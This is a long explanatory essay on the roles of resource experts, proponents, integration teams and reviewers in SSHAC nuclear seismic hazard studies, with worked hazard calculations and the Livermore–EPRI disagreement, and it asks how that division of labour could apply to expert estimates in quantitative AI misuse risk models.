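# Expert roles in nuclear seismic hazard studies as a model for AI risk estimates

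## Seismic hazard studies, AI risk models and the judgments they need

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often, on average, earthquake shaking at a site will exceed each of a range of levels. Engineers use it to decide how much shaking a dam, a bridge or a nuclear power plant must withstand. The method comes from work by Allin Cornell and Luis Esteva in the late 1960s. According to the engineer Brendon Bradley, it then spread through a computer program by Robin McGuire, and in 1970 Mexico drew the first national hazard maps to use it directly.

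The earthquake shaking that matters for a nuclear plant may occur once in ten thousand years or less often, and nobody has records that long. Experts have to use judgment instead, and they often disagree. In 1997 a group of US specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), published a procedure for handling these disagreements, which nuclear hazard studies in several countries now follow. It separates the experts who present data from those who argue for a particular model, and makes a third group responsible for weighing the data and models and producing the final probability distribution.

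Like seismic hazard analysts, researchers who estimate the harm people could do with artificial intelligence, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, have few events to count and turn to experts. Some of their estimates depend on both machine learning and another field. Whether the seismic division of labour would help with those estimates depends partly on how similar the two calculations are.

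### What a seismic hazard analysis computes

Engineers have long had a simpler, deterministic alternative, in which they choose a fault, assume the largest earthquake it can produce, and calculate the shaking at the site. A review panel of the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, observed that this approach usually ignores how often such an earthquake happens and has no formal treatment of uncertainty. *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Baker, 2015) makes the more basic objection that there is no worst case to find. Shaking varies so widely, even at a fixed magnitude and distance, that someone can plausibly propose a higher level than any a designer picks. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture recorded accelerations from 0.15g to more than 1g, where g is the acceleration of gravity.

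The probabilistic method takes in every earthquake that could matter and weights each by how often it happens. The analyst starts with a list of sources: faults or, where nobody can identify the faults, whole areas in which an earthquake might start anywhere. For each source the analyst estimates how often earthquakes of each magnitude occur (typically, one more unit of magnitude makes them about ten times rarer) and how far from the site they are likely to be. A ground-motion model, an equation that researchers fit to past recordings, then gives the probability of each level of shaking for a given magnitude and distance. The last step combines all of this:

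$$\lambda(IM > x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(M_i > m_{\min}) \int_{m_{\min}}^{m_{\max}} \int_{0}^{r_{\max}} P(IM > x \mid m, r)\, f_{M_i}(m)\, f_{R_i}(r)\, dr\, dm$$

The left-hand side is the yearly frequency with which the intensity of shaking, *IM*, exceeds the level *x*. The right-hand side is a sum over earthquake sources. Each source contributes its yearly number of earthquakes above some minimum size, multiplied by the chance that one of them shakes the site harder than *x*, averaged over the magnitudes *m* and distances *r* it might have. The two functions *f* are the probability densities of magnitude and distance.

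Baker gives the example of a site with two faults. Fault A produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake 10 km away once a century on average, a rate of 0.01 a year. Fault B produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake 20 km away once in 500 years on average, a rate of 0.002 a year. An old and simple ground-motion model gives a 4.3% chance that shaking at the site exceeds 1g in an earthquake on Fault A, and a 15.8% chance for Fault B. The yearly frequency of shaking above 1g is 0.01 × 0.043 + 0.002 × 0.158 = 0.000746, or about once in 1,340 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking produces a hazard curve. Above roughly 1.5g, Fault B contributes more than Fault A, even though it ruptures only a fifth as often. Baker notes that rare large earthquakes also dominate the strongest shaking at real sites.

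If earthquakes occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one exceedance in *T* years is $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$, where λ is the yearly frequency of exceedance. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment of Palghar District, Maharashtra, India* (2026) uses this conversion. For Baker's site, the chance is about 3.7% in 50 years.

### Randomness, ignorance and the logic tree

The formula already contains uncertainty, since nobody knows the size or place of the next earthquake, or how hard it will shake the ground. Specialists call this variation, which they treat as random within a given model, aleatory variability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. For example, nobody yet knows whether the largest earthquake this fault can produce is a magnitude 7 or 7.5, or which of four published ground-motion models fits the region.

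The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. The National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of its review of the SSHAC report, compares two ways of modelling a site in the eastern United States. The first treats earthquakes as striking at random across a region, and the second assumes an unknown number of faults in unknown positions. The total uncertainty and the mean hazard are about the same in both. But the second model counts what looked like randomness as ignorance, so a much larger share of its uncertainty is epistemic.

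To represent epistemic uncertainty, analysts build a logic tree. Each branch holds one set of models and values and yields its own hazard curve. Each branch also carries a weight, which Baker describes as the degree of belief that it is the best model of the real world. The weights add up to 1. Suppose that a tree has only two branches, which differ over the yearly frequency of some damaging level of shaking:

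| Branch | Weight | Yearly frequency | Weight × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority model | 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.000008 |
| Minority model | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.000020 |
| Mean | | | 0.000028 |

The mean hazard is the sum of the last column. The median is the frequency at which the accumulated weight, counting up from the lowest branch, reaches one half. Here it is 0.00001, the value on the majority branch. Other fractiles are found the same way, so the 85th percentile is 0.0001. Published hazard curves often show several fractiles. For example, *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) shows the median, 5th and 95th percentile curves for L'Aquila in central Italy, taken from a European hazard model.

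In the two-branch tree, the minority model has a weight of 0.2 but accounts for 71% of the mean. If the experts raise its weight to 0.3, the mean rises by about a third, to 0.000037, and the median does not change. The National Research Council panel pointed out that averages over several orders of magnitude depend mostly on the largest values. This effect widened the gap between two rival studies of the eastern United States in the 1980s.

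The panel's comparison of the two eastern models gives a reason to prefer the mean, even though a few pessimists cannot move the median. The choice between random regions and unknown faults changes the amount of epistemic uncertainty, so it changes the median and every other fractile but hardly changes the mean. A decision based on the median therefore depends partly on how analysts classify uncertainty. The panel concluded that decisions should depend on the mean alone if nobody expects it to change during the life of the facility. If new research may well change it, the owner should allow for that too, because strengthening a finished plant costs far more than the owner would gain from learning that the hazard was lower than expected.

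Many decisions therefore depend on the mean, which is sensitive to how much weight a few people give to an alarming minority view. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018, tell experts to drop a model they find indefensible rather than keep it at a token weight for the sake of inclusiveness. This matters because a 1% weight on a branch with a yearly frequency of 0.001 adds 0.00001 to the mean, as much as the whole hazard under the majority model above.

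The guidelines require the experts to produce the center, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its limits. The Commission acknowledges that no quantitative test can show that they have succeeded, so it looks for assurance in how the study was conducted and in the judgment of independent reviewers. This is why the field has written so much about who takes which role.

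### An AI risk model as a chain of nodes

Little in the formula is specific to earthquakes. Analysts have also applied it to tsunamis and volcanoes, and *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (Todowede, 2026) applies it to the British power grid, with generator failures in place of earthquakes and drops in grid frequency in place of shaking. At one important threshold, the result agrees with the system operator's own estimate to within a factor of 1.5. Todowede had four years of operating data, including some 70,000 half-hourly records for a typical large power station, but no comparable data exist for AI misuse.

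Researchers do have many test scores. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a score for a dangerous capability is an input to a risk model and should not be treated as its output. To get from the score to a risk, an analyst has to lay out the steps from the capability to the harm, then estimate how likely those steps are and how severe the harm would be.

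Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The expected yearly damage is, in essence, a product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The third factor is itself a chain. An attack succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so

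$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i} P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where $s_i$ is success at step *i* and *B* is the hardest task on some benchmark, or standard test, that the attackers' AI system can solve. Each quantity in such a model is a node. Many nodes, like the steps of this chain, are probabilities that take the earlier steps as given.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts fit together. Fifty criminal groups each make 20 ransomware attempts a year. Without AI, a group has a 0.2 chance of building malware that works against its target, then a 0.5 chance of getting it into the network, then a 0.4 chance of locking enough files to force a payment. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.04, so 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed each year. At $1 million per successful attack, the damage is $40 million a year.

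This is the baseline, and uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in attackers' success, speed or numbers. Murray and colleagues distinguish between a higher probability of success, a greater number of attacks, and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. Because the factors multiply, a proportional change or error in any one of them changes the total by the same proportion.

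The AI risk model closely resembles the seismic formula. The number of attackers and their attempts give a yearly rate of initiating events, as earthquakes do, and the chain of steps gives the probability that an attempt succeeds. But a seismic hazard analysis estimates only the shaking and leaves damage to a later study, whereas the AI model also estimates losses in dollars. Attackers, unlike earthquakes, also respond to their chances of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that more criminals would presumably try if success became more likely, and that its model leaves this link out. The difference that matters most for choosing experts is the evidence behind the estimate at each node. A modern ground-motion model is based on thousands of recordings from dozens of earthquakes, whereas the probability that a criminal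 group with a certain AI system can build working malware is based on a benchmark score, some incident reports from before the system existed, and someone's judgment.

### One node, two fields

That malware step is a cross-field node, meaning that its value depends on both machine learning and another field, here cybersecurity. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues ask experts roughly this question: if a certain benchmark task is the hardest that a language model can solve nine times out of ten, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop this type of malware? To answer, an expert has to infer what else a model of that ability could do, then judge which of those abilities would help against existing defences and which defences would hold regardless.

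A machine learning researcher is well placed to judge the first part, including whether the benchmark tasks were in the model's training data, how much better it would do with tools and repeated attempts, and how far skill on short puzzles tends to carry over to long projects. Those judgments do not settle whether the malware would get past the detection software that companies use, or whether writing malware was what held the group back, since criminals can also buy it. A security specialist who investigates break-ins knows both, but may have no good basis for predicting the model's behaviour on an unfamiliar network from a solved puzzle.

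The node could perhaps be split between the two people. The machine learning researcher would estimate the chance that the model can write evasive malware, and the security specialist would estimate how often the group would succeed with and without such a model. If, again with invented numbers, the researcher says 0.3 and the specialist says 0.6 with the capability and 0.2 without it, the node is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32. Compared with the baseline of 0.2, this raises the yearly damage from $40 million to $64 million.

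The two experts may understand "evasive malware" differently. The researcher may have in mind code that defeats a detector in a test environment, while the specialist was thinking of code that survives for weeks on a monitored corporate network. If the researcher would have given only 0.05 for the harder task, the node is 0.22 and the damage is $44 million. In that case, most of the uplift came from a misunderstanding, though neither expert made a mistake in their own field. Murray and colleagues raise a similar concern about how finely to divide a model. Experts on narrow sub-questions may each picture a different mechanism, and the combined estimate may then describe no coherent scenario. I think splitting the node still helps in most such cases, but only if someone who understands both halves checks that they are consistent.

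Recruiting people who know both fields would help. Murray and colleagues look for such people, and give their scarcity as a reason for trying language models as substitute estimators. Even good specialists find it hard to infer the risk of real attacks from test results. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, their answers diverged more as the benchmark task became more difficult. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to real uncertainty about what success on advanced tasks implies for real-world attacks. Biosecurity models have similar nodes. The chance that a novice with an AI system could grow a virus depends on what the system can explain and how much of the work requires practised manual skill, and few people can judge both.

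Someone still has to set a probability distribution for the node, and no single field can supply it. That leaves open who should provide the evidence, who should argue over what it means, and who should set the probability. The machine learning researcher could present the benchmark result and its limits without giving a view on the attack. The security specialist could argue that present defences will hold, and take questions from someone who doubts it. The two could then set the probability together, or leave it to people who have listened to both and have no model of their own to defend.

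## Who does what in a SSHAC study

In a SSHAC study, resource experts provide the evidence, proponent experts argue over what it means, and a technical integration (TI) team sets the probabilities. A panel of independent reviewers follows the work from the first plan to the final report.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) directs new studies to its 2018 guidelines. These build on the 1997 SSHAC report, which followed two large studies of the eastern United States that had disagreed, and on the NRC's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*. None of this guidance is legally binding. The writers of the 2018 guidelines interviewed 27 practitioners, and two of the writers, Kevin Coppersmith and Julian Bommer, had worked on a large study for a proposed nuclear plant in South Africa. The NRC's claims that an arrangement works well are therefore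 based on the experience of people who run these studies, not on controlled comparisons.

A hazard study must have five features to count as a SSHAC study:

1. Every participant has a defined role, with stated duties and required attributes.
2. The TI team evaluates all the data, models and methods that could matter to the hazard at the site, including their gaps and limits.
3. The team integrates what it has learned into a model that gives the center, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations.
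4. The team documents its reasoning, in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the hazard calculation.
5. Independent reviewers follow the whole study and give the sponsor their conclusion in a closure letter.

The Commission believes that many seismic hazard studies, perhaps most, would fall short of this standard even at the lowest of its four levels. A study qualifies only if its team set out to meet the requirements and said so in writing, so nobody can apply the label afterwards.

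### Resource experts, proponents and integrators

A resource expert presents a data set to the TI team, explaining how it was collected, how precise it is and what it leaves out. The expert may also present a model or method without advocating for it, and must answer the team's questions candidly. The expert may not interpret the material for use in the hazard estimate. The Commission looks for people who know a region or data set deeply, often from years of published work, and can be impartial about it.

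Restricting resource experts to data is hard because, according to the Commission's guidelines, most problems in earth science have no clear boundary between data and interpretation. A seismic reflection profile, for instance, is a picture of underground layers made from echoes. Some people would count only the picture itself as data, while others would include the faults a geologist has drawn on it. The person leading the session tries to keep resource experts to the data but accepts that some will stray into interpretation.

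A proponent expert advocates a particular model, method or value, which may be the expert's own, a colleague's, or not yet published. The proponent has to give its technical basis, defend it against challenges, and admit its assumptions and weaknesses. Proponents need the same depth of knowledge as resource experts, but they do not weight the alternatives or own the final model. One reason to keep them out of the weighting is that, as the Commission notes, people tend to favour models they know well or wrote themselves. The team can still learn what proponents know without that preference determining the weights.

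The guidelines divide the TI team's work into evaluation and integration. During evaluation, members gather the existing data and models, question the people who know them best, and test models against observations where they can. During integration, they build the logic tree and justify every model and weight in it. Members need a strong technical background, the ability to judge alternatives objectively, and some familiarity with ways of expressing uncertainty, although the project's leaders can teach the last of these. They also need much more time than the outside experts, because they attend every workshop and stay until the end of the project, while a resource or proponent expert may attend only one workshop. The Commission advises against letting one organisation dominate the team, and asks members to give their own judgments rather than their employers' positions.

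A TI lead runs each team. The lead chooses and briefs the outside experts, chairs the sessions, watches for bias, and presents the case for any important model whose proponent cannot attend. Other members have to accept the lead as a peer, so the lead needs good technical standing as well as experience with hazard studies. The lead must arrange the removal of any member who is unqualified, does not do the work or keeps taking sides, and who cannot or will not change.

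The team as a whole has intellectual ownership of the result, which the NRC distinguished in 2012 from the sponsor's legal ownership of the report. Team members must be able and willing to explain the technical basis for each model, parameter value and weight. If a subgroup builds part of the model, the rest of the team has to understand and endorse that part.

Seismic hazard is a small field, so an ideal team member may also have developed one of the competing models, and must be willing to criticise it like any other. The guidelines also allow a team member to act as a proponent for a set part of a workshop, provided that everyone present knows about the switch and the member then returns to being impartial. The Commission has found this useful because people who did it were willing to point out specific weaknesses in their own models, and some even recommended against using them. That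 is encouraging, though it presumably depends a lot on the person. The audience knows when a member is speaking as a proponent, but cannot tell from the announcement whether that member is really impartial afterwards.

### Two teams that share variables

A full seismic study usually has two TI teams. One describes the earthquake sources, including where they are, how often they produce earthquakes and how large those earthquakes can be. The other works out how strongly an earthquake of a given size at a given distance shakes the site. The hazard formula combines their results, so both teams have to define magnitude and distance in the same way.

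The source team must state its earthquake rates in moment magnitude, the scale used by nearly all modern ground-motion models. Most of these models also measure distance from the whole area of fault that breaks rather than from a single point. The source team therefore has to specify the depth of earthquakes and the direction and slope of faults, even in areas where it has not identified specific faults. A project technical integrator coordinates the teams and looks for mismatches between the source team's output and the inputs the ground-motion models need. In several successful studies, one of the TI leads has also done this job, though the combined workload was heavy.

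A similar problem arose in the cyber example, where a machine learning researcher and a security specialist had different ideas of "evasive malware". But the two seismic teams can agree to use an established magnitude scale and then do most of their work separately, whereas evasiveness has no agreed scale. One team with both kinds of expert may therefore work better for a cross-field node than two teams with a coordinator, though seismic experience is not enough to establish this.

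### Reviewers, sponsors and regulators

The participatory peer review panel reviews both the technical work and the process. It checks whether the team has considered the full range of data and models and justified its choices, and whether the study has followed the steps that its level requires. The Commission wants the panel members to be recognised specialists who together cover every technical part of the study. All of them must understand the SSHAC principles, but only some need to have worked on a SSHAC study before. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of an employer.

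Reviewers take part from the start because if they discover at the end that the team missed an important data set, the team may have to repeat almost the whole study. But reviewers who are involved early may start to shape the model and then approve their own work. Under the guidelines, reviewers should therefore only observe for much of the study and stay out of the technical assessments.

A reviewer's job is to decide whether the team has adequately justified its model, not whether the reviewer agrees with it. The review panel can point out missing data, models or proponents. It judges the team's reasons for including, excluding or weighting a model, but does not review the weights themselves in detail. The chair removes comments that come from one member's scientific curiosity and have no bearing on the study.

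The chair also has to bring the panel to a common view. In 2012 the NRC urged panels to make every effort to avoid a minority opinion. This advice is a little odd in a procedure meant to represent disagreement. A common view gives the sponsor a clear answer, but a reviewer with a serious doubt may come under pressure to drop it.

The panel also cannot be fully independent, because the field is so small. The Commission expects that reviewers and team members will know each other and may be working together on other projects. It asks them to disclose possible conflicts of interest, but these do not automatically disqualify anyone.

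Several other people support the study or have a stake in it:

| Role | Duty | Limit | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study, states which results it needs and appoints the project manager | Does not intervene once work has begun, except to change the schedule or the required results, or to answer questions | Understands the essential parts of the procedure |
| Project manager | Handles contracts, budget and schedule, and carries messages between the sponsor, the reviewers and the technical teams | Leaves specialised technical questions to the technical leaders | Has managed large projects and knows the procedure well |
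| Specialty contractor | Collects new data or carries out analyses for the TI teams | Acts as a resource expert when presenting the results, and so does not advocate | Is an expert in the particular task, and impartial |
| Hazard analyst | Runs the hazard calculations, from the first sensitivity tests to the final curves | Works from a written specification and does not interpret ambiguous inputs | Understands hazard calculations thoroughly, but needs no SSHAC experience |
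| Regulator | Observes the workshops and later decides whether to accept the study | Stays out of the technical discussion, but may comment or ask questions at the end of the day | None specified |

After the reviewers have made their decision, the regulator makes its own. It can accept the study, accept it with exceptions or reject it, although the NRC considers the rejection of a properly conducted study highly unlikely. Regulators have sometimes done more than observe. The NRC mentions two regional studies that it sponsored and in which its own staff took part.

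### A Level 3 study from start to finish

SSHAC studies have four levels, and Level 1 is the smallest. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Commission asked the owners of American nuclear power plants to reassess their earthquake hazard. Every plant in the country can now rely on a Level 3 study of either its own site or the wider region.

The work begins with a project plan, which the reviewers comment on. A database manager then starts to collect the papers, maps, earthquake catalogues and measurements that the TI teams ask for. Some of this material comes from government agencies, universities or companies, and it may include unpublished reports. The teams all work from the same database. They also record what they looked at but did not use, so that later readers of the report can tell whether they knew about a given piece of evidence.

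**Workshop 1** is about data. Workshops typically last three to five days and have 25 to 50 attendees. Before the first one, the hazard analyst may run rough calculations to find out which unknowns affect the answer most. The Commission recommends showing the results only as ratios to a base case, so that the audience can see that an assumption doubles the hazard without seeing what the hazard is. If the experts saw the actual figures, they might become attached to an early one, or steer towards the level of shaking that the plant owner's chosen design is meant to withstand.

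Once the teams know which issues matter, resource experts present the data that bear on them. The teams ask how to obtain each data set and what other data exist. Sometimes they find a gap that new fieldwork could fill within the study's schedule and budget. In 2012 the NRC insisted that expert judgment should cover only the uncertainty that remains after appropriate data collection and analysis.

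**Workshop 2** is about models. If possible, proponents of opposing views speak one after another. The TI team often sends them questions in advance, and asks each to discuss their model's uncertainties and how much support it has among other researchers. Team members then challenge the proponents, who can also question one another. The TI lead helps proponents who present poorly, so that the team does not underrate a model because of a bad talk. Reviewers observe both of these workshops and can raise concerns in end-of-day meetings. They also send written comments after every workshop, and the TI leads reply in writing.

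The teams build their models between the workshops, in closed meetings that usually last three to five days. The Commission suggests at least four formal meetings over the whole study, with one or two reviewers observing. The teams can rarely just choose from published models and assign weights, because researchers have almost never published a complete model of the earthquake sources around a particular site, and ground-motion models from other regions need adjustment to suit the local rock. So the teams write new models. The Commission tells them to remain integrators while they do this and not become proponents of their own work, which seems difficult.

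**Workshop 3** is a check on this. The teams present preliminary models, and the hazard analyst shows what hazard they imply and which branches contribute most to the uncertainty. This time the audience sees the actual hazard figures. The reviewers, who only observed before, now question the teams directly about their reasons. The guidelines discourage teams from writing up their preliminary models in detail beforehand, because people who have spent weeks on a document are reluctant to change it.

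After at least one more meeting, the teams finish their models and send them to the hazard analyst in a hazard input document, which lists the branches, values and weights but not the reasoning behind them. This document fixes the models, so nobody can adjust them while writing the report. The TI leads then brief the reviewers on everything in the final models, sometimes for several days. They do this before the report because reviewers who already understand the models tend to raise fewer objections to the draft.

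The analyst runs the final calculations, and the team writes a draft report. Reviewers comment in writing, and for each comment the team either changes the text or explains why it has not. The study ends with the closure letter, in which the panel states whether the study followed the procedure, whether the final models capture the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, and whether the documentation is complete.

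### How a team can reject a view

A TI team must consider every relevant view but does not have to include them all. If it leaves out a model that other researchers have proposed, it has to document why. The team cannot give the model a token weight instead, partly because that would affect the mean. The Commission also objects that token weights corrupt the purpose of the study, because a weight should express how credible the team finds a view rather than record that the team heard it.

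In the two-branch example, excluding the minority model would cut the mean hazard by nearly two-thirds, from 0.000028 to 0.00001 a year. The written reasons for such an exclusion may therefore matter more to the result than anything else in the report. Reviewers can examine those reasons by asking whether the team understood the model, whether its proponent had a fair hearing, and whether the data count against it.

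The size of a weight is harder for reviewers to check. Suppose one team gives the minority model a weight of 0.2 and another gives it 0.3, with equally careful explanations. Reviewers could properly approve both, although the second team's mean hazard is a third higher. The sponsor therefore cannot learn from a closure letter which of two well-argued weights is nearer the truth. Letting the panel choose the weight would not solve this, because the reviewers would become a second TI team whose work someone else would have to review.

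Teams can also include too little. The Commission warns that people tend to underestimate how much they do not know, and that the published models may not cover all the reasonable possibilities. Four models by researchers who learned from the same recordings may agree closely and all be wrong. The team is therefore free to add branches that nobody has published, as long as it can defend them. TI leads are also supposed to warn their teams repeatedly about overconfidence and other biases, although experiments cast doubt on how much warnings help.

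### How the four levels differ

The five features apply at every level. What changes is how many people take part and how they exchange views:

| Level | Experts who evaluate and integrate | Reviewers | Contact with outside experts | Who builds the logic tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | About 2 | Little or none; the team relies on the literature | One small team |
| 2 | More than 2 | More than 2 | The team approaches people individually | One small team, sometimes two |
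| 3 | More than 5 per team | About 4 to 7 | Resource and proponent experts attend workshops | Each team agrees on one tree |
| 4 | 5 to 10 experts per panel, or 4 to 6 small teams | 4 to 7 | Resource and proponent experts attend workshops | Each expert or small team builds a separate tree, and a facilitator combines them |

Even a Level 1 study needs more than one integrator and more than one reviewer, because people with different expertise catch different problems. At Level 2, the team also speaks to outside experts by phone, email or in person, and must get their written agreement that it has recorded their views accurately. The Commission recommends paying these experts because they are then more likely to complete the exchange. A Level 2 team also runs a preliminary calculation and uses the result to reconsider its model. It can adopt parts of Level 3, such as a single workshop.

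According to the NRC, experience showed that the largest step between levels is from Level 2 to Level 3, where workshops begin and the cost and duration rise sharply. The 1997 report had given the impression that it was from Level 3 to Level 4. The sponsor chooses the level, preferably after talking to the regulator. The choice depends on how dangerous a failure of the facility would be, how uncertain and disputed the science is, how closely regulators and the public are watching, and how much time and money the sponsor has.

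Levels 3 and 4 have the same workshops and the same kind of review, but they differ in who produces the distribution. In a Level 3 study, the team argues until it agrees on a single logic tree. A Level 4 study has no such team. A technical facilitator integrator (TFI) meets each expert separately, probes the expert's reasoning, and makes sure that all the experts have the same information. Each expert then produces a complete tree, which should represent the center, body and range of defensible interpretations as that expert sees them, not just the expert's favourite model. The TFI combines the trees, usually with equal weights, and has to justify the weights.

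The TFI does not evaluate the models, but needs all the technical knowledge of a TI lead and a good understanding of bias, and must be available almost constantly. At Workshop 3 of a Level 4 study, the experts also question one another, though none of them has to change an assessment as a result. The members of a Level 3 team no longer need to question one another by that stage.

Suppose four Level 4 experts consider the two-branch example and give the minority model weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. If the experts are weighted equally, the minority model gets a weight of 0.2, and the mean hazard is again 0.000028. The expert who chose 0.5 accounts for almost half of that mean. A reader can see this because each expert's report appears as an appendix. A Level 3 team might also have settled on 0.2, but only after its members had tried to resolve their differences. A reader of the final tree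 would not see that one member had started at 0 and another at 0.5.

So a Level 4 study preserves more of the disagreement, while a Level 3 study puts more pressure on people to examine it together. The Commission considers both equally good grounds for confidence. Level 3 has become more popular, partly because it avoids separate meetings with each expert and the enormous trees that come from combining their work. One Level 4 study of nuclear sites in Switzerland ended with $10^{26}$ combinations of branches.

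### What the distribution represents

The 1997 committee wanted a study to represent the views of the "larger informed technical community", as if that whole community had carried out the study. The NRC later explained that the committee used "informed" to describe experts who had seen the project's complete database and taken part in all its discussions. Almost nobody outside the project fits that description, so the integrators had to imagine what their colleagues would conclude if they had been through the same process.

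Many people overlooked this special meaning, took "informed" to mean "expert", and so concluded that a SSHAC study was a kind of opinion poll. To prevent this misreading, the NRC restated the aim in 2012 as the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". It also replaced the committee's term "community distribution" with "integrated distribution". The NRC presented these changes as a clarification that kept the original intent. The team must still evaluate the views of the wider community.

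The wording makes a practical difference. In a poll, a model that one researcher in twenty supports would get a weight of about 0.05. A TI team may give it 0.3 if the data support it well, or leave it out if they do not. Likewise, the team can reduce a popular model's weight if it holds up poorly under questioning. This protects a good argument from being outvoted, but it gives a few people a lot of discretion. Under either wording, a team cannot defend a weight just by counting supporters.

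The NRC also distinguished the procedure from classical expert elicitation. The 1997 report had described its method as formal, structured elicitation, but by 2012 the NRC preferred the name "multiple-expert assessment". In a classical elicitation, an interviewer assumes experts arrive with the knowledge they need and uses carefully designed questions to draw out their probabilities. The experts stay independent of one another, and the organisers aggregate their answers. SSHAC experts are supposed to learn during the project. They study a common database, hear people they disagree with, see which of their assumptions affect the result, and revise their judgments before settling on a distribution.

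Classical elicitation puts more emphasis on normative expertise, meaning skill at expressing beliefs as probabilities, while a SSHAC study puts at least as much on knowledge of the subject. The assumption that experts arrive ready to answer is especially doubtful for a cross-field node. Months of shared evidence and questioning could fill gaps in each expert's knowledge, but could also spread mistakes among them. To guard against this, the Commission warns team members not to feel bound by the judgments of colleagues or of their own lead, but people who must agree on a single tree cannot be as independent as people who answer separately.

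The Commission expects larger studies to be more likely to capture the center, body and range, because more people take part and they interact more. It has no quantitative test of this, and argues that if one existed, nobody would need the study. That argument is fair for the final hazard curve, since nobody can wait thousands of years to count the earthquakes at one site, but it applies less well to the individual parts of the model. Researchers could use a few decades of recordings to test a team's range for the yearly number of moderate earthquakes in a region, or for the shaking they cause.

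## What happened in the major seismic studies

The SSHAC roles grew out of a disagreement in the 1980s. The U.S. Geological Survey had advised the NRC that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen again, there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working for the utilities, then each estimated the hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Both used many experts, but their estimates were far apart.

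### Livermore and EPRI

The two groups used their experts very differently, as the NRC later described:

| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake sources | A panel of individual experts | Six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist |
| Ground motion | A panel of five experts | The project's own staff |
| Data | Each expert asked for whatever data seemed important | Everyone used one database |
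| Contact among experts | No workshops; experts answered written questionnaires, with help from the project's leaders | Workshops on data and rival hypotheses, then a session with each team |

Both projects told the experts only a little about what their answers implied for the hazard. Livermore also kept the answers anonymous.

The two studies ranked the plants in about the same order of hazard, according to the National Research Council, so they would have led to similar choices about which plants to inspect first. But Livermore's mean frequencies were consistently higher than EPRI's, in some cases by orders of magnitude. The medians were closer, though Livermore's was well above EPRI's at two of the three widely separated sites the Research Council panel compared. Livermore's range of uncertainty was also much wider.

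Livermore investigated the gap and reported three reasons for it in 1987. The two groups had counted earthquakes from different minimum magnitudes and used different ground-motion models, and only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock. The panel pointed out that these reasons explained why the answers differed, but not why competent people with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

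Part of the explanation is that one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave estimates well outside the range of the other four. The NRC says this had a significant effect on the mean, which is plausible. If five experts each had a weight of 0.2 and one gave an estimate ten times everyone else's, that estimate would supply 71% of the mean, like the minority model in the earlier two-branch tree.

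The outlier was not the whole story, though. The NRC and the Department of Energy found another important cause in the way Livermore had handled the frequency of earthquakes, and the NRC says this was the main reason it formally revised the Livermore results. Seismologists usually describe how often earthquakes occur in a region with the equation

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

where *N* is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more. A higher *a* means more earthquakes of every size, and a higher *b* means that large ones are rarer relative to small ones. An expert can be unsure of both numbers, but they are correlated, because the line has to pass through the earthquakes that people have actually recorded. The Livermore inputs lacked this correlation.

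An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose a region has one recorded earthquake of magnitude 4 or more each year, and *b* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. To match the records, *a* has to be 3.2 in the first case and 4.8 in the second. The region has either 0.025 or 0.004 earthquakes a year of magnitude 6 or more, with a mean of about 0.015. If an analyst instead treats *a* and *b* as independent, a quarter of the combinations pair the high *a* with the low *b*, which no expert believes. That pair implies 40 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, which contradicts the records, and one a year of magnitude 6 or more. It raises the mean for magnitude 6 or more to 0.26, about 18 times too high.

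Colleagues can challenge an expert whose estimates look extreme, but an overlooked correlation needs a different remedy. In the example, each range is reasonable on its own, so only someone who checks what the ranges imply together will find the mistake. An AI risk model could have the same problem if experts gave separate ranges for the number of attackers and their chance of success, since those probably rise together.

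In 1993 Livermore changed its treatment of uncertainty and replaced the separate ground-motion opinions with a composite model. According to the Research Council panel, correcting for the way Livermore had elicited the experts' inputs reduced the differences in the mean from orders of magnitude to small factors. But the NRC noted that Livermore's means were still systematically higher for yearly frequencies between 0.0001 and 0.000001, which usually matter most to the risk at a nuclear plant. The NRC did not quantify how much of the original gap came from the outlier and how much from the lost correlation.

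The revision is good evidence that the handling of experts can greatly change a hazard estimate, because much of the gap disappeared without any major discovery about eastern earthquakes. The comparison with EPRI is harder to interpret. EPRI had workshops, teams and a shared database, but it had no panel on ground motion, so it could not have had an outlier there. Its mean may be lower partly because it asked fewer people about ground motion, the most disputed subject. No one knows which study was closer to the true hazard.

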